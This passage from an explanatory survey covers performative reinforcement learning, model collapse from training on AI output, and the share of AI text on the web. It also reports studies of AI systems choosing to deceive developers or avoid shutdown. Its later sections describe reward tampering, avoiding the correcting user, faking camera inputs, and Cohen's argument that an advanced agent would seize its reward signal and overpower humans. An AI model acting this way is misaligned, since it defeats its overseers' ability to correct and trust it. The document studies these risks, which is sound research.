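where the average is over policies π drawn from μ. As in supervised learning, the comparison leaves out the effect that π′ would have on the environment if the developer deployed it.

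A standard identity splits this gap into contributions from each state. Let Δ_π(s, π′) be the gain from choosing one action in state s by π′ instead of π and then going back to π. Let w_π(s) and w_π′(s) be the shares of discounted time that π and π′ spend in s, both in the environment M(π). Then

global gap(μ) = 1/(1 − γ) · max over π′ of the average of Σ_s w_π′(s)·Δ_π(s, π′).

The local gap has the same formula with w_π(s) in place of w_π′(s), so it weights each state by how often the *deployed* policy visits it. For a single policy, a local gap of zero means that no small change to the policy raises its reward to first order if the environment stays fixed.

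Local stability is always achievable. The developer runs Hedge, a no-regret algorithm, separately in every state. After each deployment, Hedge raises the probabilities of actions in proportion to exp(η·w_t(s)·Q_t(s, a)), where η is a step size, w_t(s) is the share of time that the deployed policy spent in s, and Q_t(s, a) is the total reward from taking a there and then following that policy. With S states and A actions, the mixture of the first T policies satisfies

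local gap ≤ 1/(1 − γ)² · √(S·ln A/(2T)).

The bound holds for any response, however abrupt. With ten states, two actions and γ = 0.9, it guarantees a gap of at most 1 after about 35,000 deployments, where the maximum total reward is 10.

### The survival chain

Mandal constructs an example in which a mixture is locally stable but far from globally stable. In a version with ten stages, an agent chooses action 1 or action 2 at each stage and earns a reward only if it survives all ten. In environment A, action 1 is safe and action 2 ends the run half the time. In environment B, the two actions are swapped. The environment responds to each policy by becoming whichever of A and B that policy is less likely to survive.

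Suppose the developer mixes two policies equally. One chooses action 1 slightly more than half the time and therefore gets environment B. The other chooses action 2 slightly more than half the time and gets environment A. Each has an almost 75% chance of surviving a stage and about a 5.6% chance of surviving all ten.

Changing the action at a single stage hardly helps. Action 1 is safe in A and survives half the time in B, for an average of 75%, and so does action 2. The local gap shrinks to zero as both policies approach an even split. (A single policy with an exactly even split would not be stable, because Mandal's rule for ties gives it environment A, where action 1 is better.)

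A policy that always chooses action 1 is certain to survive in A and has a 0.1% chance of surviving in B, so on average it survives about 50% of the time, nearly nine times as often as the mixture. The local measure doesn't reflect this because it is calculated as if the agent reached the later stages equally often in both environments. This policy reaches them every time in A, where it gains from its choice, and hardly ever in B, where it would lose.

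No other mixture closes the gap. The environment always becomes the worse one for the deployed policy, so no deployed policy can survive more than 5.6% of the time. Yet in each environment, either "always 1" or "always 2" is certain to survive, so at least one of them survives at least half the time on average over the environments that a mixture produces. If the developer deployed that policy, the environment would change and the policy would almost never survive. But data from the earlier environments would make it look like a large improvement, so the developer would have a reason to keep retraining.

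### Why changing transitions are harder than changing rewards

The rewards in the survival chain never change. If instead the rewards respond to the policy and the transitions don't, an alternative policy π′ spends the same share of its time in each state in every round. Hedge can limit the total gain available in each state over all rounds, so the average of these totals, weighted by those shares, is also small. Mixtures therefore become globally stable at a rate of 1/√T, however the rewards respond. The office with observant staff fits this case because the staff change what waiting earns but not how the battery drains. The staff would still need time to respond to each policy.

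If the transitions respond too, the weights change from round to round. In a given state, π′ may gain in some rounds and lose equally in others, but the gains count for more if π′ reaches that state more often in the rounds when it gains. The time the deployed policy spends in each state is a poor substitute for these weights, because π′ may go to states that the deployed policy seldom reaches.

Mandal limits the problem by assuming that all the possible transition functions lie close to one reference function. For every state and action, the probabilities of the next state may differ from the reference by at most ε_P in total, though they may jump around within that range. A version of Hedge without the weights w_t(s) then gives

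global gap ≤ 1/(1 − γ)² · √(ln A/(2T)) + γε_P/(1 − γ)³.

Further deployments do not lower the last term. It arises because changing the transitions by ε_P can change the time π′ spends in each state by up to γε_P/(1 − γ) in total, and the effect on reward adds two more factors of 1/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.9 and ε_P = 0.001, this term is 0.9 out of a maximum of 10. Once ε_P exceeds about 0.011, the bound guarantees nothing.

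The true floor may be much lower. Mandal proves that a gap of γε_P/(8(1 − γ)) can remain when the learner has only trajectories from the policies it deploys, and he concludes that a floor proportional to ε_P is unavoidable. But the proof applies only when the number of trajectories is limited. In its example, the choice of action matters in only one state, so local and global stability coincide and enough data would remove the gap. More data would not remove the gap in the survival chain, but in a two-stage chain that gap is proportional only to ε_P².

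With several learners, global stability can fail even in a fixed environment. If a second player chooses which action is safe in the survival chain, the same gap appears even though the rules never change. The players can still achieve local stability when they all run Hedge independently. Mandal also recovers global stability, up to a floor, in the class of games that *Independent Learning in Performative Markov Potential Games* (2025) introduced. In these games, a single function tracks what any player gains by changing its own policy, and this function may depend on the deployed policies.

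### Retraining an agent from its own logs

Mandal's methods for learning from samples estimate Q_t(s, a) by starting new runs from a chosen state with a chosen action, so ordinary logs are not enough. Local stability requires such runs for every action in the states that the deployed policy visits, and global stability requires them for every action in every state. A company can start such runs in a simulator, but usually not with its customers.

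*Performative Reinforcement Learning* assumes instead that the learner has only data from the deployed policy. It then needs an overlap condition, under which the best policy takes each action in each state at most B times as often as the deployed policy does. The number of samples its theorem requires grows with B². Suppose a customer-service agent hands nearly every difficult case to a human, so that only one conversation in a thousand reaches a long negotiation. If a better policy would negotiate in half of all conversations, B is at least 500, and the theorem requires at least 250,000 times as many samples as it would with B = 1.

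These papers do not study production logs, so the rest of this paragraph is an inference from their results. An agent that developers retrain only on its own logs can at best become locally stable, meaning that its logs can show that no different choice in the situations it often meets would help. Even that requires the agent to try alternatives in those situations. The logs cannot rule out a much better policy that leads through situations the agent now avoids, and its performance may stop improving simply because the logs contain so little about them. Collecting more logs under the same policy would help only slowly. Developers would learn more by deploying policies designed to reach those situations, although each of these policies may also change how customers respond.

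## The view that learning from one's own output loses information

Most of the results so far assume that each round of retraining finds the exact best fit to the data deployment produces. Researchers who study text and image models worry about what happens when it doesn't. A generative model's successor learns from a finite sample of the outputs the model could produce. If a rare output is missing from the sample and the successor has no other data, it cannot recover that output, and the model after it will lose a little more. Researchers call the resulting loss of quality or diversity *model collapse*.

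Whether collapse happens depends mainly on *outside data*, meaning training data that earlier versions of the system did not produce or influence.

### Training only on the last model's output

Two papers brought the problem to wide attention. Shumailov and colleagues (2023, published in *Nature* in 2024) trained sequences of language models and simpler generative models, each model on a fixed number of samples from the one before. Rare cases disappeared first, and then quality declined. Alemohammad and colleagues (2024) compared replacing the real data with generated data, adding generated data to a fixed real dataset, and mixing in new real data every round. Collapse slowed or stopped when enough real data remained in the mix.

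In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) repeated the replacement experiment with small language models of 9 to 125 million parameters. The first model learned from simple children's stories, and each later model was trained from scratch only on stories the previous one had written. Error on the original stories rose over the generations for every model size tested. By the eighth generation, the largest model was writing sentences such as "Mamaing Grandma's possibilitant, twice would measure how much she lovedk." Models that generated pictures of faces eventually produced only one kind of face.

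A normal distribution (a bell curve) shows how the information gets lost. Start with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, draw 100 samples, and fit a new normal distribution by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the mean and variance that make the samples most probable. Then draw 100 samples from the new distribution and repeat. The fitted variance is the average squared distance of the samples from their own mean. Samples lie slightly closer to their own mean than to the true one, so

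expected new variance = (1 − 1/100) × old variance = 0.99 × old variance.

After 100 generations, the expected variance is 0.99^100, or about 37% of the original. A typical run keeps only about 13%, because a few runs that keep much more pull up the average. Dividing by 99 instead of 100 corrects the bias, but a typical run still falls to about 36% because the random errors multiply. For example, a 10% fall followed by a 10% rise leaves 99% of the original. The mean also drifts, typically ending about 0.8 from its starting point after 100 generations.

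Nothing corrects these errors. With infinite samples, the best fit to any model's output would be the model itself, and Hardt likewise finds that pure self-training leaves a language model unchanged. Every model is then stable in the sense used in the earlier sections. With finite samples, each generation moves at random to a slightly different model that is just as stable.

Larger samples slow the process. With a million samples per generation, the variance would take hundreds of thousands of generations to halve. But a sample of any size can still miss rare items. Suppose a model mentions a fact in one document per million. A sample of a million documents has a 37% chance of not mentioning the fact, and a successor trained only on a sample without it will never learn it.

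### Keeping the old data

Gerstgrasser and colleagues object that developers usually keep their old data, so the experiments should let data accumulate. For example, the training data for the first three generations of Meta's Llama models grew from 1.4 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) to 2 trillion and then 15 trillion, and presumably mixed human and machine text.

They compare the two cases in linear regression, where a model predicts an outcome from d input features by giving each feature a weight. The true weights are w*. The first model learns from T real examples, whose outcomes contain random noise of variance σ². Each later batch uses the same inputs, but its outcomes are the latest model's predictions plus new noise of the same variance.

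Let w_i be the weights after round i, and e_i the error that the noise in batch i causes. A model fitted to batch i alone would have the weights w_{i−1} + e_i. If each batch replaces the last, the errors simply add up:

w_n = w* + e_1 + e_2 + … + e_n.

If the batches accumulate, the pool at round i contains i batches of equal size. The best fit to the first i − 1 of them is w_{i−1}, and the best fit to the new one is w_{i−1} + e_i. The best fit to the whole pool is the average over the batches, so

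w_i = w_{i−1} + e_i/i.

The tenth batch contributes only a tenth of its error, because it makes up only a tenth of the pool. Since the errors are independent, their expected squares add. Let v = σ²d/(T − d − 1) be the expected squared error of the first model. Then

error with replacement = v × n,

error with accumulation = v × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²).

The second sum never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64, however many generations follow. The table gives the error as a multiple of v.

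| Training data in each generation | 1st | 10th | 100th | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the newest batch | 1 | 10 | 100 | none |
| A pool that grows each round, all from the latest model | 1 | 2.9 | 5.2 | none |
| All batches so far, including the real one | 1 | 1.55 | 1.63 | 1.64 |
| The same amount of data, all of it real | 1 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0 |

By the hundredth generation, only 1% of the accumulated pool is real data, yet the error has hardly grown since the tenth. The pool's size alone does not explain this. If the developer discards the old batches and generates an equally large pool from the latest model, the error keeps growing, though only logarithmically (second row).

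The experiments with neural networks mostly agree. When data accumulated, the language models' error stayed level or fell. The face generator's error still rose, though much more slowly than when data was replaced, and its pictures lost minor details such as glasses. Gerstgrasser and colleagues also cite another group's experiment, which used a different type of model and a much smaller dataset. In that experiment, performance fell quickly even though the data accumulated.

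### What counts as collapse

The last two rows of the table support opposite conclusions. The accumulated error is bounded, so by Gerstgrasser and colleagues' definition there is no collapse. But at the hundredth generation the error is more than 160 times what the same amount of real data would have given. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (Wu, Zhou and Su, 2026) uses this comparison with real data and counts a model as collapsed if the ratio grows without limit. By that measure, a model collapses if its developer adds generated batches forever, because it learns nothing from the extra data, which still cost money to train on.

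Dohmatob and colleagues made a similar point in *Strong Model Collapse* (2025), proving for a class of regression models that even a very small fixed share of synthetic data can stop performance from improving as the training set grows. For example, suppose someone estimates the average height of a population whose heights have a standard deviation of 10 cm, and 1% of the records come from a model that overstates height by 10 cm. The estimate will be 0.1 cm too high on average, however many records there are. With real data alone, the typical error falls to 0.1 cm at 10,000 records, so in larger samples the synthetic records add more error than random sampling does.

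Other researchers use "collapse" differently. Gerstgrasser and colleagues list four meanings: error that grows without bound, outputs that shrink to one or a few types, outputs that become uniform, and the amplification of flaws from earlier models. Schaeffer and colleagues argued in a 2025 position paper that the term has several definitions, and much of the dispute over whether collapse is inevitable comes from these differences. For example, a model can avoid unbounded error and still stop producing rare cases, or keep its variety while its style drifts.

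### How much outside data a loop needs

Hardt's analysis of language models shows what a continuing supply of real text can do. A language model gives a probability for each possible next token. Let P* be the probabilities in the real text and P_t those of the model after round t. Suppose a share λ of the next training set comes from the current model and the rest is fresh real text. With unlimited data, retraining reproduces the mixture exactly, so

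P_{t+1} − P* = λ(P_t − P*).

Each round multiplies the remaining error by λ, as in the stable-signal result, with the real text as the signal. The height example is therefore less alarming if the generating model is itself retrained. After one round, the model overstates height by 0.1 cm instead of 10 cm, and after two rounds by 0.001 cm. Dohmatob and colleagues' result concerns synthetic data of a fixed quality.

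The model can still converge to P* if the share of fresh data shrinks towards zero, as long as it shrinks slowly enough. Hardt proves that the model converges if and only if the fresh shares of all rounds add up to infinity or some round uses only fresh data. If the shares are 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, the error after N rounds is 1/(N + 1) of the original, which tends to zero. If they are 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, the error never falls below half of the original.

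Keeping all the data from earlier rounds looks less attractive here. If a quarter of each round's new data is real and the developer keeps only the latest mixture, the error falls by nine tenths in eight rounds. If the developer keeps everything, the error shrinks in proportion to t^(−1/4), and the same reduction takes on the order of 10,000 rounds. This does not contradict Gerstgrasser and colleagues, whose analysis concerns a different error, the noise in each new batch. A large pool dilutes that noise but also preserves the mistakes in old batches.

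The regression example can include both effects. Suppose the training set has a fixed size and the latest model generates a share λ of the data. Each round then multiplies the inherited squared error by λ² and adds v, so the error settles at about v/(1 − λ²). If half the data is synthetic, the error settles a third higher than with real data alone. At 90% it settles about five times as high, and at 100% it keeps growing.

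Developers can also try to recognise their own model's output and exclude it from training. *Language Generation with Replay* (Racca, Valko and Sanyal, 2026) studies when this is possible in principle. A generator sees examples from an unknown language and must eventually produce only strings that are valid and new. An adversary may add the generator's own past outputs, including invalid ones, to the examples. If a single limit on the number of examples needed holds for every candidate language, the generator can still succeed with no more examples than it would need without the replayed outputs. It does this by restricting what it produces at first and ignoring examples that match its own output.

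If the number may depend on the language, there are cases that a generator can solve without replay but not with it. A genuine example may appear after the generator has already produced the same string. Nothing then distinguishes the example from replayed output, and a generator that discards all such strings also discards real evidence about the language. Racca and colleagues' adversary is a worst case, but a developer who filters out everything that resembles machine text has a similar problem, because the filter also removes text by people who happen to write that way.

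### Many models learning from one another

Text on the web comes from many models, so a model trained on it may pick up errors from systems its developer knows nothing about. Wu and colleagues represent this as a network in which an arrow from one model to another means the second trains on the first's output. Sources that never change, such as a supply of real data or a model its developer has stopped updating, have no incoming arrows.

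They prove that the network alone determines which models collapse. The result holds for linear regression and, in the limit of large samples, for a broader class of statistical models. A model is unanchored if no chain of arrows leads to it from a fixed source. All unanchored models collapse, as do all models that learn from them, directly or through others, but no other models do. The theorems assume that each arrow carries at least a minimum share of the recipient's training data and that batches don't grow too quickly over the rounds.

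A model trained entirely on synthetic data is therefore safe from collapse if its teacher is anchored. But a model that gets 90% of its data from real sources can still collapse if the other 10% comes from a closed group of models that train only on one another, because the group's error grows without limit and a tenth of that error does too. In one of Wu and colleagues' examples, a fixed teacher model anchors four others. If the teacher starts learning from one of its students, it is no longer fixed, and all five models collapse.

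The theorem describes what happens after infinitely many rounds, so it leaves open whether ten rounds would do noticeable damage. In *A Dominant Supplier Slows Recursive Drift More Than It Steers It*, Liu and Han (2026) ran a short experiment with eight open language models of one to three billion parameters. In every generation, each model continued short prompts from human text. The researchers mixed the results into a shared pool of 2,100 texts and fine-tuned each model on that pool, starting again from the model's original weights.

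The models drifted together over the first five generations. Common function words such as "the" and "of" fell from 211 to 78 per thousand words, and the texts contained more chains of loosely related long words, though they did not become repetitive. The next five generations added less than a fifth as much drift. When people had written a quarter or half of the pool, the models changed in the same way but more slowly. With half, they were about 1.7 generations behind a comparable group without human text.

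Liu and Han also tested whether one model could pull the others towards its own style by having Phi-2 write up to 90% of the pool. The other models moved no closer to Phi-2's text than they did when all eight contributed equally. At 90%, the group mainly drifted more slowly. The models were small and the pool was tiny and unfiltered, so the speed of the drift is weak evidence about commercial systems. But the experiment shows that a shared loop can damage writing without making it more repetitive, so a developer who monitors only repetition would miss the damage.

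### How much of the web is AI text

In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) provide the most detailed measurement, based on 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl, a public web archive that many developers use for training data. They estimate that in August 2026, about 24% of pages with enough text to analyse contained AI-generated or AI-edited text. The share had been rising by 8.1 percentage points a year since January 2025, up from 4.6 points a year in the two years before.

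The AI text is unevenly spread across sites. Visokay and colleagues ranked sites by centrality, which depends on how many other sites link to them and how important the linking sites are. On the most central sites, which include large platforms and international institutions, 11.6% of pages contained AI text. On the least central, such as the sites of small businesses and local clubs, the share was 27.5%. It was 29.5% on .com addresses and about 6% on .edu and .gov addresses.

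Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026), in Pew Research Center's *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, give a much lower figure. In a random sample of 10,000 English-language pages from July 2026, 10% showed significant signs of AI authorship. Among pages published after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, the figure was 35%. The overall figure is lower because many pages on the web predate ChatGPT. Only 10% to 15% of pages carry a publication date, and they are not a random subset, so the 35% may not hold for new pages in general.

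The gap between 10% and 24% is harder to explain. Language makes it wider, since Visokay and colleagues' estimate for English-only pages is 32.8%. Part of the difference is that Pew reports the share of pages its detector flagged, while Visokay and colleagues correct for detector errors. If a detector catches a share s of AI pages and wrongly flags a share f of human ones, then

true share = (flagged share − f)/(s − f).

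Pew's detector flagged around 1% of pages from before ChatGPT. On one standard test, an openly available version of the same detector caught 72% of fully AI-generated English texts, though with a different cutoff. Correcting for these error rates raises Pew's 10% to about 13%. The corrected figure would reach 32.8% only if the detector caught just 28% of AI pages.

The rest of the gap probably comes from what each team counted. Visokay and colleagues left out pages with fewer than 500 characters of text, which are hard to classify. The same detector flagged 4.5% of their English-only pages from before 2022, which suggests they also used a more lenient cutoff. A lenient cutoff catches more lightly edited pages but also produces more false alarms for the statistical model to remove. For English pages, the two studies' estimates therefore range from about a tenth to a third, depending partly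 on how much editing makes a page "AI text".

These figures are far from the conditions under which the replacement experiments fail. If 24% of a training set came from the latest model, the formula from the regression example would put the error about 6% above the level with real data alone, and at 35% it would be 14% above. Real training sets may have a lower or higher share of AI text than the web, because developers filter and reweight pages, and some add synthetic text on purpose. A page that a model has edited may also contain facts that only its human author knew, so not all AI text merely repeats what a model already contained. The trend is less reassuring, because the formula's excess error rises faster and faster as the share approaches 100%.

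Direct evidence that the web's AI text has harmed recent models would require comparing a commercial model with an otherwise identical one trained without that text, and none of these researchers did so. Commercial models have kept improving as the share of AI text has grown, so any damage has been smaller than the gains from other changes. But the models might have improved more without the AI text, particularly on rare subjects, where theory predicts the first losses.

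### Selection by the people who publish

Model collapse experiments usually feed every output back into training. People who use a model publish the answers that worked and delete the ones that didn't, and their choices add information that the model did not have.

In *Iterative Deployment Improves Planning Skills in LLMs*, Corrêa, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) simulated this with a four-billion-parameter language model and three kinds of planning puzzle, such as rearranging stacks of blocks. A program checked each solution, standing in for users who share only what works. The researchers fine-tuned each new model on the shortest correct solution to each puzzle from all generations so far. After five generations, the number of solved puzzles had roughly tripled for two kinds of puzzle and quintupled for the third.

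With selection, the average number of block puzzles solved rose from 52 out of 1,000 to 154. Without selection, it rose only to 79, even though the last model trained on 4,017 solutions instead of 356. Corrêa and colleagues measured progress on the same puzzles that supplied the training data, so the gains may be smaller on new ones. They saw no sign of collapse in ten generations, but they don't know whether selection prevents it or only delays it.

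They also prove that this process is a form of reinforcement learning. In REINFORCE, a standard algorithm, a model π produces outputs y_i in response to prompts x_i and receives rewards R_i. The algorithm then changes the model's parameters in the direction

(1/N) · Σ R_i · ∇log π(y_i | x_i),

which makes rewarded outputs more likely. Now let R_i be 1 if somebody publishes the output and 0 if not. The unpublished outputs drop out of the sum, and what remains points in the same direction as ordinary fine-tuning on the published ones. (Outputs from earlier models need an extra weight, because the current model would have produced them with a different probability.) Developers who train on published text are therefore rewarding whatever made people publish it, even if they never chose that reward.

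Suppose a chatbot gives flattering answers half the time and frank ones half the time, and people are twice as likely to post the flattering ones. If the next model learns only from these posts, the odds of flattery double with every generation. After five generations they have gone from 1:1 to 32:1, so about 97% of answers are flattering. If half of each training set is instead human text in which flattery and frankness are equally common, the share of flattering answers settles at about 64%. So outside data limits the loss of information, and it also limits the effect of selection but doesn't remove that effect.

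Corrêa and colleagues worry that such an unstated reward could work against a model's safety training. Unlike deliberate training on user ratings, it has no explicit reward function for the developer to inspect. People may publish an output because it is correct, funny, outrageous or good for sales, and a developer who later collects the page can't easily tell which reason applied.

### Text about AI in the training data

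Models also learn from what people write about AI, including news reports of chatbots misbehaving, science fiction about hostile machines and research papers on how AI systems might deceive their developers. A model that has learned to associate such behaviour with AI might produce it when told that it is an AI. This would be a self-fulfilling prophecy like those Merton described, except that it would work through the training data and nobody would have to believe the prediction.

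In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this by training several 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch. The baseline model learned from ordinary web text. A second learned from web text with most text about AI filtered out. Two more learned from the ordinary text plus about 1% synthetic documents, in which AI systems faced high-stakes decisions and behaved either well or badly. The researchers then told each model that it was an AI assistant and gave it thousands of scenarios. In each scenario, the model chose between two actions, one of which was misaligned, such as deceiving its developers or avoiding shutdown.

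| Training data | Misaligned choices, scenarios covered by the synthetic documents | Misaligned choices, other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

The good examples had by far the largest effect, and the bad examples had a small one. Only the effect of the good examples carried over to scenarios the documents did not cover. Removing text about AI helped in both cases, which suggests that ordinary web text already pushes models somewhat towards misaligned choices.

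Before releasing a model, commercial developers train it further to be helpful and safe, a step known as post-training. Tice and colleagues did the same, and instructed the models to be helpful, honest and harmless. The baseline model then chose the misaligned action 34% of the time, and the model trained on good examples chose it 9% of the time. The gap between them had narrowed from 36 percentage points to 25. Surprisingly, the model trained on bad examples now did better than the baseline, possibly because early training on bad behaviour makes that behaviour easier to target in post-training.

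A model's choice between two described actions is much easier to test than its behaviour as an agent over a long task, and the two may not match. Still, the experiment shows that generated text can change a later model's behaviour even at 1% of the data. Developers can also influence the result with relatively little training, since adding the good examples only during the last tenth of the training before post-training achieved most of the benefit.

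## The view that influence over one's own training is an incentive problem

Many AI safety researchers worry more about changes that improve a system's score than about drift that doesn't, such as a language model losing rare facts over successive generations. Changes that improve the score include a recommender making its users more predictable and an agent editing the tests it has to pass. These researchers say a learner has an *incentive* for any behaviour that would improve its measured performance.

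Better training usually reduces drift, but it can make an incentive problem worse, because a more capable learner finds more ways to raise its score. These researchers therefore first ask which incentives a system's design creates.

### Reading an incentive off a diagram

*Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) represents the system as a *causal influence diagram*, which has one node for the agent's decision, one or more for the utility it maximises, and others for everything else that matters. An arrow means that one thing can directly affect another. An arrow into the decision shows what the agent observes before choosing.

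One of their examples is a question-answering system that earns a reward when its answer is correct. Someone asks it whether a company will go bankrupt within a week. Investors read the answer, so there is an arrow from the answer to the state of the company, and another from the state of the company to the reward. The system can therefore earn its reward by predicting well or by announcing a bankruptcy that frightened investors then bring about, as the depositors did in Merton's story.

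Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, give an exact rule. A diagram allows an *instrumental control incentive* on a variable X if and only if the arrows lead from the decision D through X to the utility U:

D → … → X → … → U.

The definition behind the rule separates the effect through X from all other effects. Let U_{X_d} be the utility that would result if X took the value it would have had under some decision d, while the agent's actual decision stayed the same in every other respect. There is an incentive on X if, for some d and every optimal policy,

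E[U_{X_d}] ≠ E[U].

For example, suppose a recommender shows either political or apolitical posts, and political posts make users more partisan. Partisan users click on political posts 70% of the time and other users 40%, while everyone clicks on apolitical posts half the time. The best policy is to show political posts, which users then click on 70% of the time. If those posts had not made users more partisan, the rate would have been 40%, so the recommender has an incentive to change opinions. If all users instead clicked on political posts 60% of the time, the best policy would still make them more partisan, but only as a side effect. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) makes a similar distinction for intention, under which an agent intentionally causes an outcome only if the outcome helps it gain utility.

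The same diagram fits both versions of the recommender because an arrow means only that an effect is possible. A missing path rules out an incentive, whatever the numbers are, but an existing path doesn't prove that there is an incentive. Diagrams also can't show which of two incentives is stronger, and causal relationships that change over time are hard to express in them, which is a drawback for systems that change their environment.

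The method also applies to performative prediction. Steering, as Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call it, follows a path from the model to the data it produces, and from that data to the model's loss.

### Tampering with the function, the feedback or the inputs

Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, apply these diagrams to the process that produces an agent's reward. Typically, a program computes the reward from sensor readings, and people may train or correct the program with their feedback. An agent could interfere in several places:

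- It could change the reward function. Some versions of Super Mario have a bug that lets a player run arbitrary code by making the right moves, and a capable agent could use it to set its own score.
- It could change the feedback that trains the reward function. An agent whose manufacturer sends it updates wirelessly might write its own update, which always gives the maximum reward.
- It could change the inputs. A self-driving car might find a bug in its GPS receiver that makes it appear to have arrived, and stop driving.

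An agent that changes its reward function, or the feedback to that function, ends up with a different reward function from the one its designer intended. If it changes the inputs instead, the function stays intact but receives false information.

An agent can also exploit a badly chosen reward function without altering it. A cleaning robot that earns a point for each piece of litter it collects might tip out its bin and collect the same litter again. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues call this gaming and don't count it as tampering. The distinction depends on what the designer intended, because an MDP has no part of the environment labelled "the reward function". Before anyone can say that an agent has tampered, they have to specify which part computes the reward and what the designer was relying on, for example that the agent would not avoid the person who corrects it.

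### Rocks and diamonds

Their main example is a small grid in which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The designer wants diamonds there and no rocks. The reward in each time step is

R = w_diamond × (diamonds in the goal area) + w_rock × (rocks in the goal area),

where each weight w is either +1 or −1. The weights start out the wrong way round, with +1 for rocks and −1 for diamonds. If the agent walks over a square that represents the user, the user corrects them. Two other squares are switches, and stepping on one reverses the sign of the rock weight or the diamond weight.

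With one diamond, two rocks and room for all three in the goal area, the agent's main options are as follows.

| What the agent does | Reward it receives per step | Reward the designer intended |
|---|---|---|
| Visits the user and brings the diamond | 1 | 1 |
| Avoids the user and brings both rocks | 2 | −2 |
| Steps on the diamond switch and brings everything | 3 | −1 |

An agent that maximises the reward it receives will make both weights positive and bring everything. The user's correction doesn't prevent this, because after a visit to the user, the rock weight is the negative one and the agent steps on the rock switch instead.

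Tampering takes time, so an agent gains from it only if it plans far enough ahead. Suppose bringing everything takes 20 steps longer than bringing just the diamond, and no reward arrives until the agent has finished. If n steps remain when the honest agent brings the diamond, it earns n over those steps and the tampering agent earns 3(n − 20). Tampering earns more when n exceeds 30.

In the diagram for this grid, the problematic path runs from the agent's action through the next reward function to the reward. It bypasses the rocks and diamonds, which are all the user cares about. Agents with other objectives behave differently in the same grid, and some visit the user and bring only the diamond.

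In a second grid, the agent can tamper with its inputs. It sees only four squares, and its reward depends on how many diamonds it sees in the goal area. Stepping on a special square adds a fake diamond to its view, like a small picture taped to a camera lens. The agent gets the most reward by filling its view with fake diamonds and then looking at the goal area.

Here the agent and the reward function share one view, which somewhat discourages tampering, because an agent that covers its lens with fake diamonds can no longer see where it is going. If the reward function had its own camera, the agent could cover that camera's lens without obstructing its own view.

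### Why a planning agent might seek the signal

The grid has switches because its designers put them there, but *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) makes a more general argument about any sufficiently advanced agent that has to learn its goal from what it observes. People send such an agent a high reward to indicate that they are satisfied with something in the world. The agent may conclude that they were satisfied by sending the reward itself, and no observation can refute that conclusion.

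An agent might get its reward from a camera pointed at a screen that shows, as a number from 0 to 1, how well things are going. The agent could hypothesize that its reward depends on the number on the screen or on the number the camera sees. Both hypotheses predict the same rewards as long as nothing blocks the camera, so the agent can't tell from ordinary experience which is right. It can test them by holding a card with a 1 on it in front of the camera. The test will favor the second hypothesis, because the reward comes from the camera.

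Whether the test is worth making depends on how far ahead the agent plans. Suppose the agent earns 0.6 per step by doing its task, the test takes five steps without reward, and the agent plans over H steps. The test costs 3 points. If the reward depends on the camera, the agent gains 0.4 in each of the remaining steps. An agent that gives this hypothesis a probability p should therefore make the test if

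0.4 · p · (H − 5) > 3.

When H is 1,000, a probability of 0.8% is enough. When H is 10, the test is never worthwhile.

The full argument rests on six assumptions, which Cohen restates and defends in an essay, *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*:

1. The agent forms hypotheses about its unknown environment at least as well as a human does.
2. It weighs the costs and benefits of learning more, and acts rationally on the result.
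3. It has no strong built-in bias against the hypothesis that its goal is the physical signal.
4. Testing that hypothesis is possible and cheap.
5. If no theoretical argument rules an achievement out, an agent with enough possible actions can probably manage it.
6. A sufficiently advanced agent can beat a weaker one at any game it is possible to win.

Under the first four assumptions, the agent will try to control its own reward. The last two imply that it will succeed even if people oppose it. It would not stop after covering the camera. In an article for The Decoder, Cohen and colleagues point out that more energy can always reduce the risk that something damages the camera, so the agent would compete with people for all the energy on Earth. Cohen concludes that such an agent would kill everyone.

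Cohen accepts that some agents would not meet the assumptions. If an agent has only ever played chess, "the world is a chessboard" is a much simpler hypothesis than one that includes a computer and its memory, so assumption 3 may fail. Assumption 4 may fail for an agent that plans only a few steps ahead, and assumption 2 may fail for one whose training keeps it close to human behaviour. But Cohen expects developers to want agents that plan far ahead in the real world. If at least ten groups build very advanced agents without trying to violate the assumptions, he gives only a 10% chance that every dangerously capable agent will happen to violate at least one. That figure is a personal judgement and doesn't follow from the argument.

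Cohen also disagrees with Everitt, Hutter and colleagues about which kind of tampering matters. He argues that an agent that plans with a model of the world and already knows its reward function need not model that function as something it could change. He thinks the central problem is that the agent can control the observations from which it learns about its goal.

### Whether trained agents seek reward

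These arguments are about agents that choose actions for the reward they expect. Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, argues that reinforcement learning will not generally produce such agents. He calls an agent a reward optimizer if it reliably chooses to get the reward without doing the task rather than do the task without getting the reward. For example, it would rather receive the reward for eating pizza than eat the pizza.

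His objection is based on the role of reward in training. In REINFORCE, the algorithm in the previous section, the reward only scales each update, so the policy need not represent the reward at all. A robot that earns points for cans may simply learn to go after cans. It could learn to tamper only after trying it and receiving the reward. If a policy has a one-in-a-million chance of tampering in each episode, there is a 90% chance that it will never do so in 100,000 episodes of training. In that case, no update would reinforce tampering, however much reward it would have brought.

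Cohen replies that an agent can't do some tasks well without deliberately pursuing reward. For example, an agent that keeps facing unfamiliar video games, and plays each one 50 times, has to work out where the points come from and then act to get more of them. Having learned this in games, it would try the same strategy elsewhere and find that it works there too. Cohen also rejects the comparison with people, who seldom devote their lives to stimulating the reward centres of their brains. He argues that humans are born with many of their drives, so they are a poor guide to a system that gets all its goals from reinforcement learning.

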